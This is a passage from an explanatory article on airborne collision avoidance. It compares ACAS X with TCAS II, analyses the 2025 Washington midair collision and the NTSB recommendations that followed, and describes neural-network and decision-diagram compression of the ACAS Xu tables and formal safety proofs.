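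Pilots distrust advisories to cross another aircraft's altitude, so the developers adjusted the costs until the table gave such advisories mainly when the aircraft were closing fast vertically and crossing was the safest option.

### Where human judgement remains

With optimisation, designers use their judgement to set the costs and build the model rather than to write the rules. The FAA describes the costs as a way to "encode the priorities" of the collision avoidance community. Radar data cannot show how many needless alerts are worth accepting to avoid one NMAC. People may also find it hard to think in such ratios, so Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested in 2010 that designers first choose the required level of safety and then find the alert cost that achieves it. Choosing that level still takes judgement, but it is easier to discuss.

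The basic cost function also gives an NMAC the same cost of 1 whether the device failed to prevent it or caused it in an encounter that would have ended safely. Holland and colleagues report that evaluators usually focus more on the NMACs the device causes. A designer who thinks it worse to harm people through an instruction than to fail to save them could give these NMACs a higher cost, but would then have to accept more NMACs overall.

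Omissions from the model can matter as much as the costs. In 2012 an early ACAS X table issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during parallel approaches, because the model did not include such approaches. Nothing in its state represented the possibility that a converging aircraft was about to line up with the next runway, so the table could not account for it. The designers responded by giving ACAS Xo a separate table.

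Engineers can check a hand-written rule by reading it, but they can't check a table of millions of costs that way. Instead, they plot the table's advisories for selected speeds and heights and look for regions that seem wrong. These plots revealed some problems during tuning, but each plot covers only a small part of the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that regulators would still need simulations and flight tests to certify the system, and would also have to be convinced that the method for producing the table was sound.

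The state also contains no record of what a controller has told either crew. If a controller orders a descent during a "Climb" advisory, the order affects the calculation only once an aircraft starts to follow it, or through a pilot model that allows for crews disobeying advisories. Designers could add information about intentions, which the 2010 report lists as a subject for further research. This might prevent some needless level-off alerts, but the system would then depend on the same clearances and flight plans whose failures it is meant to guard against. A wrong clearance could mislead the controller, the crew and the system at the same time.

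## ACAS X in tests and service, and the 2025 Washington collision

In simulations, ACAS X prevents more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than TCAS II and alerts crews less often, but it has no service record to compare with that of TCAS. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) states that ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was not yet in operation as of January 2026. The report covers the 2025 collision near Washington, in which TCAS worked as designed and gave the crew no instruction.

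### Simulations and flight tests

Holland and colleagues tested the 2013 version of the ACAS X logic table on millions of encounters from the US radar-based model. They gave TCAS and ACAS X the same flight paths, the same kind of sensor errors and the standard pilot response. The results table shows near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as a percentage of the number that would occur without either device.

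| | TCAS II | ACAS X, 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs the device failed to prevent | 1.98% | 0.67% |
| NMACs the device caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

(The paper prints 1.90% for the first TCAS figure, but its total and percentage improvement both imply 1.98%.) ACAS X failed to prevent a third as many NMACs as TCAS did, and caused half as many. It therefore caused more than half of the NMACs that remained, compared with 45% for TCAS.

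In recorded encounters from busy US terminal areas, ACAS X called for 28% fewer disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS, and less than half as many reversals and altitude crossings. Holland and colleagues reported 50% fewer alerts overall in their results, but 59% fewer in their abstract. Both figures may overstate the improvement, because the recordings included only encounters that had triggered TCAS.

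The engineers prepared this version for a proof-of-concept flight test in August 2013. A flight test can show that the tracking, the table and the display work together in a real aircraft, but crews cannot fly nearly enough encounters to measure a risk ratio.

Later FAA studies, which ICAO cited in 2021, found that ACAS Xa improved safety by only 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. The lower safety figure is the better guide to the finished system, but it doesn't show that ACAS X got worse, because the logic had changed since 2013 and the encounters probably differed too.

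*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) compared the two systems in a simulator that the Dutch aerospace centre NLR had developed with EUROCONTROL and the company Everis. Van Beek varied the encounter geometry step by step rather than drawing encounters from radar data, and ran each case 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. Both aircraft always carried the same system. ACAS Xa generally had the lower probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and left more vertical distance between the aircraft. The angle between the two courses significantly affected TCAS II's performance but had little or no effect on ACAS Xa's.

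ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS II was smaller when one aircraft climbed steadily throughout the encounter than when it descended steadily. With ACAS Xa the risk was higher in steady climbs than in steady descents, while with TCAS II it was lower. The clearest case of ACAS X doing worse than TCAS II is still the extra alerts its early table produced on parallel approaches, which led to the separate table for ACAS Xo.

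ACAS Xa was also more sensitive to poor conditions. The performance of both devices depended most on whether the pilot responded, how long the response took and how accurate the altitude data were. Doubling one of these problems roughly doubled the probability of an NMAC with ACAS Xa, while the increase was generally smaller with TCAS II. This sensitivity matters because real crews often respond late or weakly, but ACAS Xa can still be safer if its risk starts lower. For example, using invented figures, if slow pilots raised the probability from 1% to 2% with ACAS Xa and from 3% to 4.5% with TCAS II, ACAS Xa would remain safer, though its advantage would shrink from a factor of 3 to 2.25.

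### When ACAS Xa meets TCAS II

An ACAS X unit and a TCAS unit coordinate through the same Mode S messages that two TCAS units exchange. Each message contains only a restriction on direction, so it works the same way whether TCAS's rules or ACAS X's table produced it. As with two TCAS units, whichever unit alerts first normally sets the direction for both.

Such an exchange should prevent both aircraft from climbing or both from descending, but it doesn't guarantee the result that two ACAS Xa aircraft would have achieved. ACAS Xa's optimised table sometimes delays an alert while the encounter develops. If TCAS alerts during that delay, it sets the vertical direction for both aircraft, and ACAS Xa can only choose the best advisory compatible with it. Van Beek's simulations did not include mixed pairs, and she recommended studying them next.

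In the early years of adoption, most encounters involving ACAS Xa will be with aircraft that carry TCAS. If 10% of airliners carry ACAS Xa, the rest carry TCAS, and aircraft meet at random, 1% of encounters will involve two ACAS Xa units and 18% will involve one of each. An airline that switches early will therefore rely on cooperation between the two systems in nine out of ten encounters.

ACAS Xa offers a little extra protection against aircraft without a working transponder. If such an aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B, ACAS Xa can issue a traffic advisory (TA), according to an FAA circular that the NTSB reproduces. TCAS II gives no warning in this case. Neither device issues a resolution advisory (RA), because an RA requires transponder replies.

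### Standards and adoption

RTCA, the US body in which industry and regulators write standards for aviation equipment, began work on the ACAS Xa standard in 2013 and finished it in 2018. European rules did not allow the device until March 2025, more than two years after ICAO's standards did. Until then, Boeing and Airbus would not fit ACAS Xa because they could not certify it for operation in Europe.

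That obstacle is gone, but no rule requires airlines to replace TCAS II. In March 2022 the FAA withdrew the standard under which it certified new TCAS designs. Manufacturers can keep producing their existing designs indefinitely, so they would have to change only if they could no longer get parts. The NTSB found that no ACAS Xa equipment was available for the type of regional jet in the Washington collision.

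RTCA published a standard for ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, in 2020, and one for ACAS sXu, for smaller unmanned aircraft, in 2022. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, was still only a draft in January 2026. Unlike the airliner version, it can advise turns and changes of speed, and it would stay active down to 200 or perhaps 100 feet above the ground.

### Why TCAS withholds advice near the ground

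TCAS II gives up its advisories in stages as an aircraft gets lower. Each of these heights above the ground can vary by 100 feet:

| Height above ground | What TCAS II withholds below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" |
| 1,100 feet | "Descend" |
| 1,000 feet | All RAs |
| 500 feet | The spoken part of a TA |

The device issues no RAs below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The difference keeps it from repeatedly turning RAs off and on around a single height. On a normal approach at 130 knots, an airliner descends at about 700 feet per minute, so its crew can get no RAs in roughly the last 80 seconds before touchdown.

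TCAS withholds descent RAs near the ground to avoid directing aircraft into terrain. Engineers set the general limit because TCAS could not then distinguish nearby aircraft in flight from those on the ground, and aircraft waiting to take off triggered RAs in aircraft about to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is airborne, which would remove many of these alerts, but nobody has lowered the limit. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes the altitudes as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. ACAS Xa has the same limits.

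### The collision of 29 January 2025

That evening American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people on board. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac on a charted helicopter route. Its pilot was using night vision goggles for her annual evaluation. One controller was handling both aircraft on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew.

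The jet was heading for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 crossed the helicopter route, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the correct glidepath. Two crews following the published procedures exactly could therefore meet the vertical criterion for an NMAC, which is a separation of less than 100 feet. The Black Hawk was above the route's maximum altitude, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

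Almost two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. Radio reception was poor, and the crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have indicated that the jet was changing runways. The instructor answered that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a crew takes over from the controller and keeps clear of other aircraft by eye. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it.

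A conflict alert reached the controller 26 seconds before the collision. He was talking to another helicopter, and six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight. At about the same moment, with 19 seconds left, the jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". The aircraft were about a mile apart and closing at 200 knots.

The controller next told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but a crew member briefly pressed the transmit button during the instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor repeated that he had the aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation, which the controller approved.

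The jet was 448 feet above the ground when the TA sounded, far below the minimum height for RAs, so TCAS gave no instruction. Below 400 feet, TCAS displays a TA without announcing it, and at the jet's rate of descent it would have reached that height about six seconds later.

Neither pilot of flight 5342 mentioned the traffic advisory (TA). They were completing a low turn onto a short runway at night in gusting wind, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. When another crew flew the approach in a simulator, both pilots rated the workload after the TA as intolerable. The pilots of flight 5342 apparently saw the helicopter about a second before impact and pulled up. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

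In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, not reviewing it properly and not acting on warnings. It also cited excessive reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. It listed the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

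### An instruction ignored and an instruction withheld

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. ICAO then adopted a rule on which instruction prevails in such a conflict, but it could not help the jet's crew near Washington because TCAS did not issue an RA. PSA's manual instructed pilots to follow an RA even against a controller's instruction, and the NTSB thought the crew would probably have followed one.

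Pilots can also easily misread the absence of an RA. At 5,000 feet, a TA that doesn't develop into an RA usually means that the danger has not increased, but below 900 feet the danger may have increased without an RA, because TCAS no longer issues them. The cockpit display shows "TA ONLY" when RAs are unavailable, but a crew in the last turn before landing has little time to read it. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what altitude TCAS stops issuing RAs, and only one answered correctly.

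Withholding RAs also made the other safeguards more important. The tower routinely relied on helicopter pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight. With no RA available, the pilots' eyesight was also the main last resort, so one mistaken identification could defeat both safeguards. The tower's conflict alert did not depend on their eyesight, but controllers heard it often. It was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the accident, and the NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances.

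Clearer rules and better training can help when people overrule a safety system, but they cannot make it issue an instruction that it was designed to withhold. Engineers have to change the altitude limit for those instructions, or airspace designers have to make sure that something else covers encounters below it.

### What other equipment might have done

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the NTSB with different equipment, running each case at least 100 times with varied sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored TAs and followed every RA, beginning to respond five seconds after an initial RA. The NTSB separately worked out when a display using ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, would have alerted the jet's crew.

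| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% lower risk of an NMAC |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with its present limits | A TA 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower risk of an NMAC |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with TCAS II unchanged on the jet | More than 50% lower risk of an NMAC |
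| ADS-B In display with spoken alerts on the jet | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |

Most of the improvement comes from lowering the limit. If the risk with the present TCAS is 100, the old logic with a lower limit brings it below 35, and the new logic brings it below 10. The current ACAS Xa would have been no more able than TCAS to issue a climb advisory.

These figures cover one encounter in which the pilots follow their RAs, so they don't show how much a lower limit would disrupt other approaches. Around this airport, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. RAs in even a small share of those encounters could force many crews to abandon safe landings close to the ground. ACAS Xa's better logic might avoid most of these alerts, but that needs testing on ordinary approaches as well as on the accident.

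The value of an ADS-B In display is harder to quantify because it depends on pilots finding the other aircraft and reacting. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and change the flight path. That left the jet's crew only six or seven seconds to spare after the TA, compared with more than 46 seconds after the first simulated ADS-B alert. The crew would also have heard where to look from that alert: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending."

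The helicopter's crew already had tablets that could show such traffic. The tablets could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but they were not connected to the crew's helmets, and Army pilots said they were too busy to look at the tablets when flying low.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position. The NTSB found that the crew had probably tried to switch the broadcast on, and that wrong transponder settings prevented it. The Associated Press attributed the missing broadcast to security concerns, and Army rules did exempt such flights from broadcasting. Its absence did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no equipment to receive it and radar was tracking the helicopter. An ADS-B In display on the jet would still have shown the helicopter, because ground stations can rebroadcast radar positions.

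### The recommendations and the ROTOR Act

The NTSB recommended that the FAA:

- require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofit existing ones
- study whether ACAS Xa can safely issue TAs and RAs at lower altitudes, and require the change if it can
- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once RTCA has published the standard
- add the other aircraft's direction, height and distance to spoken TAs
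- require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions.

It asked the military to adopt the same ADS-B In requirement for its own aircraft.

An ADS-B In display can warn a crew earlier than TCAS or ACAS X, before they need a last-resort manoeuvre, but it is not a substitute for either system. It issues no RAs, and the FAA doesn't intend pilots to use it to separate themselves from other traffic. It also depends entirely on ADS-B data, whereas ACAS X checks broadcasts against transponder replies.

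NTSB board member Todd Inman supported the recommendations but warned against expecting quick results. Many older regional jets have no suitable equipment available, and attackers can jam or fake ADS-B broadcasts. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to write an ADS-B In rule, then repealed the requirement in 2018. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA wrote that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements. At the NTSB's hearing the following summer, an FAA official supported requiring ADS-B In.

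After the accident, the Senate and the House passed competing safety bills. Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement on civilian aircraft, but that the military provisions were still unsettled. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee announced a final agreement among four House and Senate committees in *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

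Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that the agreed bill would require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must broadcast its position, including military aircraft. The deadline is 2031, according to Walsh (2026) in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, and the bill also provides for reviews of helicopter routes. Both chambers still have to pass the agreed text. Cruz said in November that he believed they could do so before the end of the year.

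## Compressing the tables into neural networks

ACAS Xu needs a separate table to advise unmanned aircraft to turn. This table was too large for the computers already on aircraft, so researchers looked for a more compact way to store its values. Their best-known solution is a set of small neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the results match given examples. The networks need about a thousandth of the space, but they only approximate the table.

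### The size of the table

Just as the table for climbs and descents reduces horizontal motion to one number, the table for turns reduces vertical motion to one number. But it still needs five others to describe the encounter as seen from above. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft
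- its direction, relative to one's own heading
- its heading, relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the other aircraft's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

The number of states is the product of the numbers of values these variables can take. The early prototype that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states. Each state has a cost for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, and left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). That makes 600 million costs, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The optimisation had originally produced hundreds of gigabytes, but the designers had already reduced the table by a factor of 180 by removing states where the costs change smoothly.

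The tables in the published standard are larger still. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values for each variable: 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 times. Multiplied together, these make

41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 states.

There is one such table for each of the five previous advisories. Each takes up 944 megabytes, so together they need about 4.7 gigabytes.

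Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted ACAS Xu to run on existing equipment. There was no formal limit, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 megabytes would fit. For comparison, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Ordinary file compression would not have helped, because the device would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it.

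### From one network to 45

Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), first trained a single network with the seven variables as inputs, the five costs as outputs, and six layers of units in between. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. During training, a computer repeatedly compared the network's costs with those in the table and adjusted the weights to reduce the error, going through the whole table 1,200 times in four days.

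The network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and took up 2.4 megabytes, but calculating the costs for one state took about 50 times as long as looking them up in the table. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 aircraft at once, and because their positions are uncertain, it has to evaluate several possible states for each, which can mean hundreds of calculations every second. Julian and colleagues tried removing the least important connections, but removing 60% of them doubled the errors, and the gain in speed would still have been too small.

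They solved the problem by dividing the table among smaller networks:

1. They split the table by previous advisory, which has five possible values, and by time until loss of vertical separation, for which they used nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gave 45 parts of about 2.7 million states each.
2. They trained a separate network on each part. The previous advisory and the time are fixed within a part, so each network needs only the other five variables as inputs. It still produces all five costs.
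3. In flight, the device picks the network that matches the previous advisory and the time remaining, runs only that one, and compares the five costs.

*Reluplex* (2017), a paper on verifying these networks, describes each as having six layers and 300 units in total. With 50 units per layer, each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so all 45 networks have 598,725. At four bytes per number, that is again 2.4 megabytes, consistent with the paper's figure of less than 3 megabytes. The device runs only one network at a time, which takes 3% less time than a table lookup.

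### How a small error changes the advisory

The device needs the costs as well as the best advisory, because it averages them over uncertain states and combines them when several aircraft are near. Training normally minimises the squared error in each cost, which can give accurate costs but the wrong advisory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is already in a strong left turn to avoid another:

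| Advisory | Cost in the table | Error | Cost from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 20.0 | +0.5 | 20.5 |
| Clear of conflict | 20.6 | −0.4 | 20.2 |
| Weak left | 21.5 | +0.2 | 21.7 |
| Weak right | 26.0 | −0.3 | 25.7 |
| Strong right | 28.0 | +0.1 | 28.1 |

In the table, "strong left" has the lowest cost, so the aircraft should keep turning. The network instead gives the lowest cost to "clear of conflict", which ends the turn. Yet every error here is smaller than the single network's typical error of 0.92, and the costs have a standard deviation of about 18.

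Errors of this size would do no harm if "strong left" were better by 10, but they matter near a decision boundary, where two advisories have almost the same cost and even a tiny error can change which one is lower. One wrong choice there should do little harm, since the costs in the table differ by only 0.6. But those costs are correct only if the device makes the best choice in every later second. If a network has similar errors throughout a region, the device may repeat the wrong choice for several seconds or switch back and forth between advisories.

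Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, a measure of error that penalises some mistakes more than others. The penalty is heavier when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of another, since these errors can change the choice. The penalty factor is four times larger for the best advisory, to balance the four others. In the example, the errors for "strong left" and "clear of conflict" would both incur the heavier penalty. If the signs of those two errors were reversed, the costs would be 19.5 and 21.0. The errors would be just as large, but the penalty would be lighter and the advisory would stay the same.

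With ordinary squared error, the single network matched the table in 72% to 74% of the states where the table advised a turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90% and 94%. Over all states the mismatch was 2%, because "clear of conflict" covers much of the table and is easier to reproduce. The order of the other advisories is less reliable. Julian and colleagues reported in 2016 that the network's best two advisories differed from the table's in 24% of states. This could matter when a message from another aircraft rules out the best advisory and the device has to use the second.

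The asymmetric loss also interfered with a cost that ACAS Xu adds in flight to discourage ending a strong turn too early. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 20.0 and "strong left" 20.6. Adding 1.0 to "clear of conflict" makes "strong left" the better choice. But training with the asymmetric loss tends to widen the gap, perhaps giving 19.5 and 21.0, and then the same added cost is not enough to keep the aircraft turning. Julian and colleagues corrected this by training the networks to preserve the choice that the table gives after these in-flight costs are added.

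The table also contained an abrupt step. If an advisory is in force and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their present courses, "clear of conflict" carries an extra penalty, which disappears suddenly beyond that distance. Networks represent smooth changes more easily than sudden ones, and the step caused errors even in distant parts of the table. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data, calculated it separately with a short formula, and added it back to the network's output.

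### The networks against the table

Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters with the table and with successive versions of the 45 networks:

| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per million encounters | 147 | 185 | 145 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters with an interrupted alert | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

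The first version alerted less often than the table and allowed a quarter more NMACs. The two changes to the training eliminated the excess NMACs. The final networks interrupted fewer alerts than the table but reversed more turns. They allowed two fewer NMACs per million encounters, which is too small a difference to show that they are safer, so they probably performed about as well as the table.

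The single network had looked better in an earlier test of 1.5 million encounters, with 18% fewer NMACs than the original table. Julian and colleagues think a network can outperform the table it copies because its cost estimates vary smoothly. The prototype used the costs of the nearest state listed in the table, so its advisories changed in jumps. In one encounter, a network alerted seven seconds before the table did and avoided an NMAC. If smoothness is the reason, though, a better way of estimating costs between the listed states might improve the table just as much. The earlier test also concentrated on near misses, so it is weak evidence of how often the network would alert in ordinary traffic.

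### Other ways to shrink the table

The simplest alternative is to store each cost less precisely. Using two bytes per cost instead of four cuts the table's size in half, and earlier work on ACAS Xa found no appreciable loss of performance. But the Xu prototype's table would still take up 1.2 gigabytes.

Another method, which Julian and colleagues called "origami" compression, is to store repeated blocks only once. They divided the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories, and looked for tables that were nearly identical or mirror images. A strict definition of "nearly identical" preserved almost every advisory but saved too little space, while a loose one merged tables that should have stayed separate.

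A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a group of states, for which it stores the average costs. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states.

| Method | Size | States where the best advisory changes | Keeps the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origami, strictest setting | 813 MB | 0.3% | Yes |
| Origami, loosest setting | 173 MB | 11.6% | Yes |
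| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | More than 6% | Yes |
| Single neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% | Yes |
| Binary decision diagrams | 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each of five tables | None | No |

Of the methods compared, only Boniol and colleagues' binary decision diagrams are both small and exact. A binary decision diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. A full tree of these tests would be enormous, but the diagram stays small by merging branches that lead to the same results.

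The researchers wrote each state of the published tables as 30 binary digits. They numbered the values so that neighbouring ones differ in a single digit, which makes merging easier because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. A better order of tests cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They checked the finished program against every entry in the tables and found no differences.

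The diagrams are also fast. On a desktop computer, a diagram took an average of 0.45 microseconds to make one decision, compared with 1.6 for a network and 123 for the original table. On four small embedded computers, which could not hold the table, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514. On a programmable chip, a diagram never took longer than 2.2 microseconds. Speed alone doesn't rule out the networks, since 300 calculations at 514 microseconds each would take only about 0.15 seconds. But worst-case times matter in safety equipment, and on the embedded computers they were much shorter for the diagrams.

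The diagrams achieve this by discarding the costs. ACAS Xu compares costs to choose an advisory when there are several other aircraft, so the diagrams work for only one at a time. Without the costs, they also can't average over uncertain positions or account for costs added in flight. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest cost would need about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. A network reproduces the table less accurately, but it can be used in all of these calculations.

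### What is approved and what is research

No certified ACAS X is known to use a neural network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by designers of ACAS X, explains that manufacturers receive the optimised table and program their equipment to look up costs in it. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa and Xo, TSO-C219, is based on that design. Katz, Moss and colleagues mention neural networks only as recent research, and they expect that certifying systems that use them will require new regulatory processes. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European regulator, EASA, was still consulting on its latest guidance for artificial intelligence in 2026.

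The airliner version had less need for a network because its tables were smaller, and storing each repeated block only once compressed them enough. For ACAS Xu, a network avoids the cost of certifying a computer with more memory, but someone must then convince regulators that the network is safe. That is not worthwhile if new aircraft computers can hold the table anyway. Julian and colleagues point out that, with more memory, compression could instead make room for a larger and more detailed table.

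Research papers use the name ACAS Xu, or something close to it, for three different things:

- The early prototype is the table with 120 million states and the 45 networks trained on it. The networks are public, but the developers told Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, that they could not release the training data or source code for regulatory reasons.
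- HorizontalCAS is a simplified open-source substitute. It fixes the speeds of both aircraft, and the version that Christensen and colleagues used has only about 2.2 million states.
- The published standard uses lookup tables with about 449 million states for its turn advisories.

Faults in the prototype networks, and safety proofs about those networks, therefore don't necessarily apply to the standard. Bak and Tran (2022) specify that they tested an early prototype in their title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

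Boniol and colleagues compared five of the prototype networks with the published tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of states where they advise one. The public networks therefore cannot substitute for the published system, especially when an aircraft needs to turn. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the compression lost, because the networks were copies of an earlier table with a different grid.

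## What has been formally proved

Engineers may miss an encounter that ends in a collision, however many they simulate. A formal proof covers every encounter that a mathematical model allows, but its conclusions apply to real flights only as far as the model is accurate. Researchers have proved properties of hand-written rules, one version of the ACAS X lookup table, and neural networks for simplified systems that are not used on aircraft. Some proofs cover a single advisory and others a whole encounter, but all depend on assumptions about pilots, sensors and the other aircraft.

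### An early proof for TCAS

In 1997 John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch published a proof about how TCAS resolves a conflict between two aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, reports that Lygeros and Lynch derived by hand a minimum vertical distance between the aircraft at closest approach. They assumed that one aircraft would end up with an advisory to climb and the other with one to descend, but did not prove that TCAS always achieves this.

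The assumption that the two resolution advisories have opposite senses held at Überlingen, but the aircraft still collided. Guaranteeing a minimum distance therefore also requires an assumption about how crews respond to their advisories, and no analysis of the logic can show that real crews will respond that way.

Other researchers designed new avoidance manoeuvres that were easy to prove safe, which avoided the difficulty of analysing an existing device. Their proofs don't apply to a device that engineers designed for other reasons.

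### Where an ACAS X advisory is safe

Jeannin, André Platzer and their colleagues, working with the developers of ACAS X, worked out a "safe region" for each advisory instead of trying to reason about the optimised table directly. An advisory's safe region is the set of positions where the other aircraft could be without any possibility of an NMAC, provided the crew followed the advisory. The researchers then compared these regions with what the table advises.

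The derivation for "Climb, climb" shows the method. The advisory requires a climb rate *c* of 25 feet per second, or 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on with a closing speed *v*. The other aircraft is *h* feet higher at a horizontal distance *r*, and never changes course. The crew respond at once, with an acceleration *a* of at least a quarter of a g.

1. On the lowest path the advisory permits, the crew accelerate at exactly *g*/4 until they reach 25 feet per second and then hold that speed. After the first three seconds, they are *ct* − *c*²/(2*a*) feet above their starting height, or 25*t* − 39.
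2. An NMAC can occur only while the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. That begins at *t* = (*r* − 500)/*v*.
3. The crew keep climbing and the other aircraft stays level, so if they are above it at that moment, they will be further above it afterwards.
4. At that moment they must be more than 100 feet above it.

The advisory is therefore safe if

*h* < *c*(*r* − 500)/*v* − *c*²/(2*a*) − 100.

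This version applies if the crew reach the full rate of climb before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues derive further formulas for shorter distances and for aircraft that are already climbing or descending.

When two aircraft are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, the climb is safe if the other aircraft is at any height below about 725 feet. The climb may also be safe if the other aircraft is much higher, but the model cannot guarantee it, because the crew may climb faster than the advisory requires.

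The region shrinks when the pilot responds more slowly. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) also considers a pilot who takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate the wrong way at up to *g*/3 in the meantime. In the same encounter, this pilot could lose about 48 feet of altitude and would then have to stop a descent before climbing, so the limit falls to about 440 feet.

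The researchers then described the encounter as a program that repeats indefinitely. In each round, the device either keeps its advisory or picks another whose safe region contains the other aircraft, and the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera, which checks every step of a proof by computer, to prove that this program never reaches an NMAC, however often the advisory changes. Issuing no advisory also counts as safe if the device could still issue a safe one a second later.

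They also proved that any encounter between aircraft on straight tracks reduces to a head-on one. If the aircraft would pass *n* feet apart horizontally, the 500-foot radius becomes √(500² − *n*²) feet, and if *n* exceeds 500, there is no danger.

### Unsafe advisories in the table

The theorem covers a device that issues an advisory only in situations within that advisory's safe region. The real ACAS X table was not built that way, so Jeannin and colleagues compared its advisories with the safe regions. For the July 2014 version, they checked the first advisory in 4,461,600 head-on situations and found that 44,306 (1.0%, although the paper prints 1.2%) were outside the advisory's safe region. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

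A check of the next version covered every point in the table's grid, 649 billion in all. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, 2.3% of the points had an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed. With an immediate response, 2.4% did. The remaining points include those where no advisory would have been safe. The figure is probably lower for the delayed response because a delay leaves fewer points with a safe alternative, so fewer count as mistakes.

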